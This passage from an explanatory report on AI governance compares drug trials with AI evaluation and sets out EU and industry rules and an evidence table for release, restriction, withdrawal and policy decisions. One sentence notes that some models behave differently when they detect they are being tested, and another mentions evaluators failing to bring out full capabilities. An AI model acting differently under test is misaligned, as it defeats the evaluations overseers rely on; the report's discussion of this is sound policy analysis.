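Drug testing works in a similar way. After laboratory and animal studies, researchers usually give a new drug to a few dozen people to look for immediate dangers. They then test it in a larger group of patients, and finally compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case.

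Weidinger and colleagues describe how reports to a US database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Because the reports showed that males aged 12 to 17 were most affected, officials could limit the risk without withdrawing the vaccines. They issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for that group. Findings after release can also improve later trials. For example, race-related failures recorded in a database of medical device problems led to new guidance on who should take part in device trials.

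AI models differ from drugs in several ways that weaken the comparison. A drug stays chemically the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, whereas a developer may change a model several times a year, so the results of one stage may not apply to the next. Trials can test a drug against a stated purpose, but developers design general chatbots for open-ended use. Unlike drugs, some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

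Another difference is that patients in a drug trial agree to take part, which the Philadelphia police had not done. An AI agent can also act on the outside world during its earliest tests, whereas a drug can't harm anyone until someone takes it. The drug model therefore suits a narrow product, such as a system that reads X-rays, better than a general agent with internet access.

### What rules and commitments require

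The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers decisions before and after release. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code asks developers to define how much risk is acceptable and to leave a safety margin. The margin is there in case the model improves after the assessment, evaluators did not bring out its full capabilities, or users get around its safeguards. Developers also have to report their reasons for going ahead.

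If the risk remains unacceptable after a developer adds safeguards, European and other guidance calls for more safeguards, a halt to deployment or a recall. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US, and found that only the EU had enacted duties to report on monitoring and on serious incidents.

Large American developers have also made voluntary commitments in their safety frameworks, most of which rely on capability thresholds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, crossing a threshold can lead Meta to stop a model's release or development, while Anthropic and OpenAI respond with stricter safeguards. These frameworks often lack the safety margin that the European code requires, and they tend to cover the same few severe risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. A fall in pupils' unaided marks would not cross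 any of these thresholds, so a school authority has to write its own conditions into its contract.

Some developers support a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Other industries have long used safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. Outsiders also know far less about how companies decide to use new systems internally than about how they decide to release them, although companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

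### Evidence for four decisions

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how bad a mistake would be and how easily the decision could be reversed. Suppose a credible report suggests a 10% chance that a medical chatbot's new feature is injuring 50 people a month. The expected harm of five injuries a month is enough to justify switching the feature off during an investigation, but not withdrawing the whole chatbot permanently, particularly if some users have no other source of advice.

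Laws that ban or limit a use of AI usually need stronger evidence than a single company's decision does, because they cover many products and are slow to change. A law that only requires companies to collect or report information can be justified by weaker evidence.

| Decision | Evidence from tests | Evidence from use | When there is enough to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | A search for severe or irreversible harms in the version people will use, and trials with people if the effect depends on them | Results from each stage before the next begins | The remaining risks are mild, visible and reversible, or the stage is small enough to contain them |
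| Restriction | An attempt to reproduce the reported harm, during the restriction if necessary | A few credible reports with some sign that the AI contributed | The expected harm exceeds the cost of a temporary limit |
| Withdrawal | A check on whether a safeguard or an earlier version would solve the problem | The number and severity of harms, and what users would do without the system | Harm continues despite restrictions, or one more case would be intolerable |
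| Public policy | Early warning of what systems can do or may soon do | Effects measured against a comparison group, for more than one company's products | For reporting duties, a plausible risk; for bans and limits, a measured effect or a danger too severe to wait for |
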